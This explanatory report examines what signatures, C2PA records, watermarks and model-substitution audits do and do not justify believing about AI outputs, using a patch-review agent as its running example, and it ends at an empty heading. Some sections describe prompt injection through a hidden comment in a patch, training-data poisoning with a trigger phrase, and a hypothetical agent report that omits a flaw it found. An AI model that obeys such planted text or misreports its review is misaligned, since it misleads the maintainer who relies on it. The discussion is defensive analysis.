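# What knowing who produced an AI output does and does not justify believing

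## Three questions about an output: who made it, was it changed, should it be believed

The provenance of an AI output is information about where the output came from and what has happened to it since. Provenance matters because people and other AI systems now have to decide whether to rely on code, images, analyses and decisions that they did not see an AI system produce. In this report, the overseer is whoever must decide whether to rely on an output, and the author is the system that produced it.

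Engineers have built many tools for establishing provenance, most of them cryptographic. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files. OpenAI embeds such records in the images its DALL·E 3 generator makes, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents. The EU's AI Act and a California law require machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content. Philosophers have argued since Hume, and in India since the Nyaya school, about when a person may believe something because someone else said it. Both bodies of work bear on how much an overseer should believe on learning who produced an output.

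The example used throughout is a software maintainer who receives a patch, a small change to the code that handles uploaded files. An AI agent (a language model that can open files and run programs as well as write text) reviews the patch and reports that it introduces no security flaw. The agent's report has a valid digital signature naming the model. The maintainer can merge the patch or hold it back.

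The maintainer might want to know whether that model really wrote the report. An output is authentic if it comes from the author whose name it bears. The maintainer might also want to know whether the words on the screen are the words the model wrote. An output has integrity if nobody has altered it since the author produced it. Most of all, the maintainer wants to know whether to believe the report. That depends on whether the author is trustworthy, meaning sincere and competent enough about this claim that its word is a good guide to the truth.

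A valid signature is evidence of authenticity and integrity. On its own, it is not evidence of trustworthiness, though a green tick beside a sentence can easily make it seem so. False assurance is having more confidence than the evidence supports because one has mistaken proof of origin for proof of truth.

### The trouble with the word "authenticity"

Specialists disagree about what "authenticity" means, which makes it easy to assume that authenticated content is true. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe authentication as checking that content comes from a legitimate source, that nobody has altered it without authority, and that the signer's identity can be verified. They state that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". A reader's trust in the content should depend on how much they trust the signer.

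*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the C2PA standard, uses the word in almost the opposite sense. The team, based mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, uses "provenance" for a file's history and "authenticity" for matters such as whether the content truthfully represents real events. So they write that C2PA offers "provenance signals, not proof of authenticity".

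Both groups agree that a perfectly signed picture can mislead, but they use different words for what the signature does not establish. A reader who sees "authenticity verified" used in the origin sense but understands it in the UMBC sense will believe that an expert has vouched for the content.

The Microsoft glossary adds to the confusion by reserving "authentic media" for material that a camera or microphone captured. By that standard, no AI-written report could be authentic, whoever signed it. This makes it easy to count AI authorship against an output, which would be a mistake. As Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, AI generation does not indicate untrustworthiness, since many of its uses, such as removing the background from a photograph, are legitimate.

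From here on, authenticity concerns origin only. An authentic report can be false, and a forged one can be true.

### Genuine but wrong, true but forged, sound but altered

Suppose the model wrote the report and the report arrived unchanged, but the patch is still flawed. The agent read the changed function and missed that one kind of upload skips the length check. Every cryptographic test correctly passes, because the tests check only who wrote the report and whether it was changed.

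A formula from the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes it plain why. The survey defines output integrity for an AI system by the equation

Output = Program(Input)

and describes trusted computers that issue certificates showing that the equation holds: this response really is what this system produced from this prompt. (The equation covers authenticity and integrity together.) The survey presents this assurance as something a user must have in order to trust an output, which is fair, but it is a necessary condition and no more. Program is the model as it is, blind spots included. If the model overlooks a certain kind of flaw, then overlooking it is what Program(Input) amounts to, and the certificate faithfully certifies the oversight.

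In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages. The files carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built. These named the correct source repository and build process because the attackers had got their own code running inside the legitimate build. The records accurately described a process that outsiders had steered. The attack violated process integrity, the condition that no outsider steers how the author produces the output. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for such attestations, wrote, "A signed artifact is not necessarily a trustworthy one." SLSA argues that a build platform with stricter isolation would have stopped this attack, but adds that even strict isolation does not ensure that the source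 code was written with good intentions.

A contributor who wants the patch merged might forge a report that it "introduces no security flaw", putting the model's name to it without running a review. If the patch happens to be clean, the report is true and the maintainer who merges because of it comes to no harm. But the maintainer believes the report because a capable reviewer has supposedly checked the patch, and no reviewer has. A forgery can also pass a signature check. Many public registries of software packages sign whatever their users upload, and Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, observes that a release pushed with a stolen access token gets the same signature as one from the project's real workflow.

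Alteration in transit is a separate problem. Suppose the agent reported that the patch introduces no security flaw as long as a certain setting stays off, but that condition is lost before the report reaches the maintainer. Although the agent wrote the report and did careful work, the maintainer is about to act on a claim the agent never made.

The standard defence is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, which changes if the bytes do. Software does not always use this defence. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install software components, would detect malicious code that a compromised repository had inserted into legitimate packages. Fewer than half used tamper-checking lockfiles (stored lists of the expected components) by default, and only two verified the integrity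 of every package they downloaded. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a hash can show only that the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded them, not that they were ever the right bytes. If the maintainer's system hashes the report after the proviso has gone, every later check will pass.

### From "S asserted that P" to "P"

Believing the agent's report because the agent made it is believing testimony. Philosophers use "testimony" for any statement offered as true that a hearer might believe because the speaker made it. This includes a stranger telling someone the time, although everyday English reserves the word for witnesses.

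A belief that rests on testimony can lose its support. A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Suppose the maintainer finds in the logs that the agent never opened the changed file: the report is no longer a good reason to think the patch safe, though nobody has found anything wrong with the patch. (Defeaters come in more than one kind, and the difference affects what an overseer should do next.)

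The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, gives an exact account of what belief in testimony requires. Let S be the speaker, P the claim, and U the particular utterance in which S makes it. The hearer starts from "S asserted that P" and wants to arrive at "P". Between them lies a gap, since people lie and make honest mistakes. Fricker looks for the weakest further premise about S that would close it. The finished argument runs:

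1. S asserted that P, by making utterance U.
2. S is trustworthy with respect to U.
3. Therefore P.

In the middle line, "trustworthy" has to describe what S is like, and one must be able to learn this without first settling whether P. Fricker rejects a weaker reading, the bare conditional "if S asserts that P, then P", which means only that it is not the case that S asserts P and P is false. This conditional would be enough to get from S's assertion to P, but it is true whenever P is true. So a maintainer who has already checked the patch line by line and found it clean thereby knows that "if the model reports no flaw, there is no flaw", while knowing nothing about the model. The maintainer's belief then rests on that check, and the report adds nothing to it. If trustworthiness meant only this, an overseer could not tell how much of the case for P came from the speaker and how much the overseer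 already had.

Her final definition meets that demand. S is trustworthy with respect to U if and only if

- U is sincere, and
- S is competent about P on this occasion, meaning that if S were to assert P sincerely, P would be true.

The argument then goes through in two steps. S asserted P, and the utterance was sincere, so S sincerely asserted P. By competence, whatever S would sincerely assert on this point is so. Hence P. (The hearer does not need certainty about any of this. Good evidence for the premises gives good, if inconclusive, support for P.)

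The words "if S were to" make the competence clause cover nearby possibilities as well as what happened. For example, the same model with the same tools might have been given a slightly different patch, one missing the length check. If it could easily have reported "no security flaw" there too, and meant it, then it is not competent about this claim, even if today's patch is fine and today's report happens to be true.

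The definition is also deliberately narrow. It concerns one utterance about one claim, so a speaker's general reputation is at best evidence about whether to trust that utterance. Fricker notes that someone notoriously inaccurate about many things can still be relied on about what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a mediocre model may be entirely trustworthy when it reports that a file contains a certain line, while an excellent one may miss a subtle flaw in an unfamiliar library.

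In this argument, a signature supports the premise that S asserted that P. Authenticity shows that the assertion came from S, and integrity shows that P is what S asserted. Fricker takes this premise for granted, which is reasonable for ordinary conversation, where the hearer can usually see who is talking. An overseer reading a report that has passed through several pieces of software can't see who produced it, so cryptography is useful there. But a signature doesn't support the premise about trustworthiness. *AI Identity* finds the same limit in engineering, where provenance can prove where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does.

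The author's name is still useful. Sincerity and competence are properties of S, so nobody can start looking for evidence of them without knowing who S is. The maintainer can use the name to find S's past work, but the name helps only if the maintainer then checks that work.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to an agent's action a proof that the action satisfies a formally specified condition. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation, so a maintainer who held one would not be relying on testimony. But somebody has to write the condition in logic. This is plausible for "This function never reads past the end of its buffer" but not for "Introduces no security flaw", because nobody has a complete list of what counts as a security flaw. For open-ended claims like the second, the overseer still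 has to ask about the author.

### What sincerity could mean for a model

Fricker defines a sincere speaker as one who believes what she asserts. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, and it would be impractical for a maintainer to have to settle that question before merging a patch.

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) apply the theory of testimony to AI by taking what they call an instrumental stance. They assess whether a system's outputs function as if it had the relevant properties, without assuming that it has beliefs or knowledge. Marchal and colleagues similarly treat honesty as behaviour that can serve the same function as the human virtue, whatever goes on inside the system. In the patch review, a report is sincere if it matches what the model found in its own working, which includes the files it read, the tests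 it ran and the conclusions it drew along the way. If a test flagged a memory error, the agent's notes recorded the error as real, and the final report left it out, the report is insincere. If the agent checked properly but failed to recognise the error, the report is sincere and the agent is incompetent on that point. The maintainer gets a bad patch either way, but the remedies differ, because comparing the report with the working can expose the omission but not the oversight.

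A sincere report has to depend on the model's working, so that a different finding would have produced a different report. A report that matches the working only by coincidence should not count. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) studies the statements that language models make about their own minds and argues that these can be evidence only if they meet conditions of reference and causation. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the small, curated set of example dialogues used later. That origin explains why models produce the denial, without reference to whether they are conscious. Similarly, training could leave a model with the habit of ending every code review with "no security issues found". The phrase would often agree with the working, but it would carry no information about the patch.

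Some philosophers would object to calling an AI output testimony. Fricker's definition of testimony excludes cases where the hearer treats speakers as barometers, correlating their noises with the world without regarding them as agents, and Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls what systems like ChatGPT produce fake testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), however, observes that people already engage with AI systems on factual matters as "informants", a term it takes from a different philosopher, Miranda Fricker, and not as instruments like thermometers. Whether the output counts as testimony matters less to the maintainer than one might expect, because even with a barometer, one needs some fact about the instrument to get from "the needle points to rain" to "it will rain".

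An objection with more practical consequences comes from Sparrow et al. (2025), who argue in *The Testimony Gap* that nobody can hold a machine accountable for its output, and that its "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Reliabilists will reject this, because they hold that a source can justify belief simply by being dependably right. A reviewer that almost never misses a flaw does seem to give the maintainer a reason to merge, regardless of who takes responsibility for it. But if Sparrow et al. are right, a signature that names only a model doesn't identify anyone who can answer for the claim, so the maintainer needs to know which person or company deployed the model.

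## Naming the author: what has to be known about an AI system

A person's name identifies one individual, with one memory and one set of habits. If an engineer's name is on two patch reviews written a year apart, the maintainer can assume that the same person wrote both. A model's name justifies much less. It is usually the name of a product with several parts: a file of learned numbers, the software that runs it, instructions somebody wrote for it, and programs it can call. Several companies may supply these parts, and any of them can change overnight while the name stays the same.

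The maintainer has to settle what S is before asking whether S is trustworthy. How precisely S must be identified depends on what the maintainer wants to infer. For example, nobody needs to know the details of the serving software to rely on a report that a file contains a certain line.

### The parts that shape an output

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and most of what the model can do depends on them. The name "GPT-5" identifies the weights loosely, while a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" identifies them more precisely. If the maintainer doesn't know which version wrote the report, they can't safely assume that anything learned about the model elsewhere applies to that version.

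Providers also often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves money but can reduce accuracy. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which changing the serving software altered a model's outputs even though the weights and settings stayed fixed. A maintainer who doesn't know how a service compresses the model or what software it runs can't infer from a published test score that the service performs as well, because the developer may have tested a different build.

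System instructions are text that the operator, the person or company running the agent, places ahead of every request. Suppose the operator instructs the agent to report only critical flaws. Then "introduces no security flaw" means "introduces no critical flaw", and a maintainer who reads the sentence literally believes something that nobody asserted. A reader who doesn't know the instructions can't infer much from what a report leaves out.

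The agent's verdict also depends on the documents it looks up. If it finds a page that wrongly says a library checks upload lengths by itself, and a second company's model reads the same page and agrees, the maintainer has two reports that rest on one source. Agreement between models is weak evidence until one knows what each of them read. Some of the text may also have been lost before it reached the model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, warn that gateways, which pass requests on to many companies' models, may impose shorter length limits than the model's own. If a gateway dropped the last third of a long patch, the verdict covers only the first two thirds.

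An agent can check code only in the ways its tools allow. If the maintainer doesn't know whether the agent could run the test suite, the agent's statement that it checked the upload code doesn't show that it ran any code.

A model's choice of words is also partly random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Each report is therefore only one of many the model could have produced from the same request. If a contributor requested ten reviews of a patch and forwarded the only one that reported no flaw, the maintainer would have an authentic, unaltered review that was nearly worthless as evidence. A single review that reports no flaw does not show that the model usually reports no flaw in that patch.

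That trick is one reason to ask who the operator was. Sparrow et al. want somebody who can answer for the claim, but the maintainer also wants to know if whoever arranged the review had a stake in the result.

Finally, the named model may not have done the work. Marchal and colleagues expect people to rely increasingly on agents that deal with other agents. A lead agent might divide the patch among several helpers and sign a summary. The finding about the upload code would then come from a helper, perhaps a cheaper model, and the lead agent would be passing on testimony. The lead agent's competence at reviewing code doesn't show that the helper was competent.

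### Testing whether a service runs the advertised model

Most users reach a model through an API, a connection that takes in text and sends text back, so they never see the weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put the auditor's problem in terms of probabilities. The advertised model gives each response y to a prompt x the probability P_spec(y|x), and the service really produces responses with probability P_actual(y|x). The provider is honest if

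P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

for the prompts that users send, and has substituted another model if the two differ for some of them. The auditor can't read off either side of the equation, and has to estimate from samples.

The worst results so far come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints (an endpoint here is one model as offered by one service) at three of them. Their main tool sends a set of crafted queries and measures how far the answers lie from those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights. (The wrong model wasn't always a weaker one: one service's "GPT-5-mini" matched GPT-5.)

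When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six endpoints whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. False alarms at that rate would explain only about one of the eleven mismatches among the 24 endpoints, though six endpoints are a small sample for estimating an error rate. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof. They also chose services that hide their suppliers, so the 45.83% mismatch rate is not an estimate for established providers.

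The "Gemini-2.5-flash" endpoints at all three resellers matched Gemini-2.5-flash, yet they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% at Google's own service. The tests can't establish why. An overseer who checked only the model's identity would have confirmed it and still badly overestimated the model's accuracy on these questions.

A provider who swaps the model on only one request in ten is harder to catch. Mei and colleagues do it by running the advertised model themselves, which requires public weights, and measuring how unlikely each returned response is under that model. Let s_t be the surprisal of the t-th token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Let H_t be the surprisal one would expect at that point, and σ_t² its variance. The score of a response is

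z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

If the advertised model wrote a response, its score, z, should usually lie near zero. Honest providers use different temperatures, which shifts all the scores in a batch, so the method first finds the one temperature that best centres the batch on zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3, because a substitute model produces more of them than the advertised model would.

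The audit used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 endpoints where no model had been swapped. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform and giving long answers, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. Heavily compressed models also passed the audit when their answers were short.

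To set the audit's alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues had to list in advance the configurations that count as honest, including various temperatures, compression levels and repetition penalties. Statistics can't decide what belongs on that list. When the researchers left out the repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Another endpoint, whose provider openly adds its own system instructions and so deceived no one, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether its outputs come from "the same author" depends on whether the system instructions are part of the author, and a security review should treat them as part of it.

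For agents, wording may be the wrong thing to compare. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider, and instead compares which tools a model chooses in set situations. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions it was tried on. Tool choice seems closer to what the maintainer cares about, since a reviewer that writes in the expected style but stops running the project's tests is more dangerous than one that changes style but still runs them.

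These audits estimate how an endpoint behaves over many requests, so they do not identify the author of a particular report. A service that passes an audit can switch models the next day. A dishonest provider might also recognise the test queries and send only those to the advertised model.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Even honest providers change their systems. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten providers. They asked for one token back, along with the probabilities the model had given to the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the team compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only large jumps.

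They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows whether the suspected changes happened. Two providers declined to give details about earlier ones, and two more didn't reply. The method is sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, but it can't distinguish a new model from new instructions or new hardware. It also works only on endpoints that return probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, did.

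In one publicly known case, xAI's model Grok ran on the social network X with altered system instructions three times in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues report that the alterations were blamed on rogue employees twice and on a bad update once. Users saw the name "Grok" before, during and after each alteration. Even a certificate identifying Grok's exact weights would not have alerted them, because the alteration was in the text supplied to the model before their questions.

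### When an outsider steers the work

The agent reads the patch, so a hostile contributor could hide a comment in it telling AI reviewers to approve the change. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material under review as one stream of text, and may treat part of the material as an instruction.

If the agent complies, its report is authentic and unaltered, but the contributor chose the verdict, so the report lacks process integrity.

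In Fricker's argument, the premise that S is trustworthy about this utterance is now false, for one of two reasons. The agent may have noticed the missing length check and left it out of its report, following the instruction in the comment, which makes the report insincere. Or it may have skipped the upload code altogether because of the comment, which makes it incompetent on this occasion. The maintainer might find the omission in the agent's notes, but needs a list of the files the agent opened to find the skipped code, since the agent wrote no notes on files it never opened.

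An outsider can also steer an AI tool by taking over a computer used by someone authorized to work with it. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that, according to the company, the attackers had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October, they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems, and the theft followed nine days later. Because the attackers reportedly got in through a hijacked computer, the case should not be classified as prompt injection.

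Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that attackers having AI was nothing new and the novelty was "that the victim did". Segal also says that no other step in the attack needed a model, which is a reason for caution about claiming that AI made the theft possible. Still, anyone at Binance who had asked which system was acting on 20 October could have been correctly told "our own tool" without learning that a thief was directing it.

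### Poisoned training data: a different author or a worse one?

Chauvin and colleagues list hidden backdoors among the changes an attacker might make to a model. Suppose somebody plants examples in a model's training data so that the model overlooks missing length checks whenever a file contains a certain phrase. One could call the resulting reviewer either an impostor or the genuine model with a blind spot.

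Whether a poisoned model is a different author seems to depend on when the poisoning happened. If it happened before the developer fixed and released the weights, there is no clean original for the poisoned model to impersonate. The poisoned model is the author, just as a doctor who learned from a corrupt textbook is still the same doctor. It is untrustworthy because it would sincerely approve some similar patches that are flawed. If an attacker altered the weights after release and the service kept the old name, a different author is now answering.

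Which checks can succeed depends on when the fault was introduced. An alteration after release changes the weights file, so comparing the file with a fingerprint the developer published would expose it. Even the one-letter test might detect it, since further training for one purpose tends to shift answers on unrelated matters. Neither check can find a fault that was already present at release. The audit that Mei and colleagues propose can't either, because it would use the poisoned model as its own standard of comparison.

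Whether the model was swapped or its training data was poisoned also affects which old reviews the maintainer can trust. If the model was swapped, the maintainer can still rely on the original model's approvals from before the swap. If the training data was poisoned, the same flawed model approved everything, so the maintainer has to recheck any patch that might have contained the trigger.

Process integrity here excludes training, even though an outsider steered the poisoned model just as surely as the hidden comment steered the review. Strangers wrote most of the public text from which language models learn, so if the term covered training, hardly any model would have process integrity. The term would then no longer distinguish a hijacked review from an ordinary one.

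### What the maintainer could ask for

For the upload patch, the maintainer could ask whoever ran the agent to supply:

- the dated version of the model, its compression level and serving software, and a fingerprint of the weights if they are public
- the full system instructions, including any limit on which flaws to report
- the exact version of the patch that the agent received, every other file and document it opened, and anything a gateway cut
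- a log of the tools it ran and what they returned
- the temperature, the number of reviews that anyone ran on this patch, and the verdict of each
- the name of the operator, any stake the operator has in the patch, and who else could direct the agent during the run
- the same details for any helper agent whose finding the report repeats

Some of this will be unavailable. A company that keeps its weights private won't publish a fingerprint of them, so the maintainer may have to settle for a dated version name and a promise to announce changes. The operator could also lie about any item, so the list is only as reliable as the means of checking it. If the patch comes from a stranger who also arranged the review, the maintainer should first check which files were opened and how many reviews were run, because those are the easiest for the stranger to rig.

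## Checking the claim of authorship

An operator can back up some details about a review with a signed record. Suppose the operator exports the agent's review of the upload patch as a PDF and attaches a C2PA manifest, a signed record known publicly as Content Credentials. The maintainer then checks the manifest with a program called a validator. Each step of the check supports a narrower conclusion than a reader might assume.

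### What each part of a signed record supports

The steps below follow version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA released in December 2025.

The software that makes the record computes a hash of the PDF. When the maintainer opens the file, the validator computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match, the maintainer can conclude that the bytes the hash covers are the same bytes somebody used to compute the recorded hash. This conclusion is weak on its own, because anyone who edits the file can replace the recorded hash with a new one. The hash also doesn't have to cover the whole file, since the standard allows the software to omit some parts.

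The hash goes into the record as one of several assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. Others might identify the software that produced it, the edits somebody made, or whether an AI model generated it. The signer makes some of these assertions and gathers others. If one assertion is that model M wrote the review, the maintainer can conclude that *somebody stated in this record that M wrote the review*. Even the premise that the agent made the report therefore rests on someone else's testimony.

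Next, the software lists the assertions in a data structure called the claim and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody should be able to produce it without the private one. A valid signature shows that *somebody able to use this private key signed exactly these assertions.* Since one of them is the hash of the PDF, an outsider can no longer edit the file and hide the change. But a thief might have the key, or a program might use it to sign anything it is given.

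A certificate connects the key to a name. It is a statement, signed by an organisation that checks identities (a certificate authority), that a certain public key belongs to a certain subject. This supports the conclusion that *the authority vouched that the key belongs to this subject.* Since version 2.0, in January 2024, C2PA has intended its own list of authorities for certificates issued to hardware and software. The maintainer might therefore learn which product signed the record without learning who was using it. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow et al. that an accountable person must stand behind a claim will need other evidence to identify that person.

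Anybody can set up a certificate authority on a laptop, so the validator also needs a list of authorities to accept. C2PA publishes one, and a validator may add others. Users may also keep a private "address book" of signers they trust. If the certificate traces back to a listed authority, *an authority that this validator accepts vouched for the signer's identity.* C2PA calls the resulting record "Trusted", which can mislead because the check covers only identity, and a Trusted signer may still be unreliable.

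Finally, the validator combines these steps into one of three results. A record is Well-Formed if it follows the standard's rules. It is Valid if, in addition, the signature is good, the certificate was in date and the validator has not found that the authority withdrew it. It is Trusted if the signer's certificate also traces to a listed authority. (To work out whether the certificate was in date at signing, the validator can use a timestamp from a separate timestamp authority.) When everything passes and the hash matches, the maintainer can conclude:

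*A signer for whom an accepted authority vouched attached these statements to the covered bytes of this file, and nobody without the key has changed either since.*

That sentence does not cover whether the statements are true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out "value judgments" about whether provenance data is good or bad, and Young and colleagues warn that a record can pass validation while containing arbitrary statements.

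The reliability of signed statements depends on how close the signer was to the events they describe. Young and colleagues argue that when Microsoft generates a picture on its own servers and signs it there, Microsoft can affirm that the statements are accurate as well as unaltered, because it is describing what its own machines did. They don't think an ordinary offline camera can offer that level of assurance, and they want cameras to sign in a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. By the same reasoning, the maintainer should prefer a record that the model's provider signed when the model produced the review over one signed afterwards on the operator's laptop. The provider could still misstate which model ran, so audits of model identity remain useful.

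### Watermarks and fingerprints

A C2PA record is usually stored in the file's metadata, which people and websites often strip. An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself. An encoder slightly changes the pixels, and a decoder can find the pattern of changes later, even after some editing.

One such system is Meta's Pixel Seal, which Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, used in their experiments. It hides 256 bits in a picture. The decoder reads 256 bits back, and the researchers counted the watermark as present if at least 75% of them, or 192, matched the expected ones. If the bits from an unmarked picture behaved like fair coin flips, the chance of reaching that threshold by luck would be

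P = Σ C(256, k) / 2²⁵⁶, summed over k from 192 to 256, ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶

Real decoders only approximate coin flips, but a detection is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It supports the conclusion that *something able to write this watermark marked this picture or an earlier version of it.*

Detecting the watermark doesn't show that the picture is unchanged, because the watermark, unlike a hash, is designed to survive editing. It also doesn't show that AI made the whole picture, since someone may have used an AI tool to touch up one corner of a photograph. An attacker may also have copied the watermark from another picture. Nemecek and colleagues report that researchers have done this with open-source watermarking tools.

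A missing watermark shows even less. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators, and a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. Providers could help by letting everyone use their detectors, but attackers could then keep altering a picture until the detector no longer found the watermark.

Fingerprint matching doesn't require changing the picture. Software computes a "soft" hash from a simplified version of the image and looks for it in a database. Unlike an exact hash, a soft hash stays the same or nearly so after small edits. A match is evidence that the file resembles one whose fingerprint somebody stored, but two unrelated pictures can also have the same fingerprint. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints can't give high confidence and recommend that a person review possible matches.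 This adds to the cost because the database has to store something for that person to look at.

All three methods work less well for text, which is most of what the overseer of a coding agent reads. Young and colleagues note that C2PA records were limited to structured formats such as Office documents and PDFs. According to C2PA, version 2.3 added plain text documents, but if someone retypes a sentence from such a document, the copy still has no record.

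Text is harder to watermark than images because it has less room for hidden changes. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million places for an invisible change. A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, and a sentence like "The patch introduces no security flaw" offers few alternatives. Young and colleagues report that detection gets worse on short texts and that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark. Soft matching has a different problem, since "introduces no security flaw" and "introduces a security flaw" are nearly the same string.

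An ordinary digital signature works on text as long as the signature and the exact text stay together. If a colleague pastes the agent's verdict into a chat message, the maintainer should go back to the signed original.

### Testing the C2PA standard

In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues, the team led from UMBC, published an analysis of version 2.2 of the specification, several validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance program C2PA uses to certify products.

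The work included the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. The researchers used CPSA, a program that analyses cryptographic protocols. An analyst describes the protocol as an exact sequence of messages, and the program assumes an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. It then works out the essentially different ways events could have gone, given what one participant saw. The analysis showed that a validator can accept a record with one timestamp even though the software that made the record used a different one.

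Golaszewski and colleagues found only two security claims in the specification. The first is that conforming validators can detect tampering with the record. The second is that they can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The team added three goals that it considers essential for any such system:

- The software that made the record and the validator agree on the timestamp.
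- Validators using the same version and the same lists reach the same verdict.
- Validators detect a change to any part of the file.

The team concluded that C2PA meets none of the five. C2PA doesn't claim to meet the last three, so the most damaging finding is the one that defeats the two it does claim. If someone steals a signing key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but the specification doesn't require validators to check for revocation. Its definition of a Valid record seems to have the same gap, because it requires only that the validator has not received a "revoked" result, which is also true of a validator that never checks.

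C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is asking an online service about a particular certificate, which could reveal something about what the user is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that letting validators download complete lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would be better for both privacy and security.

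After Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one conforming validator, Adobe Inspect, still showed the signature as valid, while another, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither displayed the revocation, so even a user who saw the correct result wouldn't have known the reason for it.

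An attacker can replace the timestamp because nothing in the signed data refers to it, and validators will show the new date without a warning. The date could matter for the upload patch, because a review from Monday is no evidence about code that the contributor changed on Tuesday. The maintainer should rely on a hash of the reviewed code instead of the date.

The team also changed the location data in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The camera leaves that data outside the hash, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. This is consistent with C2PA's claims, since it claims to protect only the parts the hash covers. But few users would guess that a location shown beside a valid signature might be unprotected.

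Genuine records can also fail validation, so an overseer shouldn't treat a failed check as proof of tampering. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The specification describes records that remain valid indefinitely, and US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

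Assessments differ on how much C2PA's certification of products is worth. Young and colleagues regard the conformance program as a foundation for high-confidence validation. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, and that nobody examined the source code or tested how the products worked. Young and colleagues' assessment comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so it warrants some caution. But Golaszewski and colleagues studied an early version of the program, and Young and colleagues say it has enforced security levels for signing certificates since version 2.3.

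Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of the team's suggestions. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Version 2.3 lets a record state which version of the specification its maker followed, which should help validators agree, but the statement is optional. The same release also extended the option to leave parts of a file out of the hash, whereas the team wants the hash to cover everything.

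C2PA doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the analysis. In an earlier white paper, C2PA (2025) distinguished its specification from the products that implement it. That would be a fair answer to complaints about a badly written validator, but not to complaints about optional revocation checks, because the specification itself makes them optional.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A maintainer can still use a valid record to rule out a careless forgery, but should separately check whether the certificate authority has revoked the signer's certificate.

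### When the record and the watermark disagree

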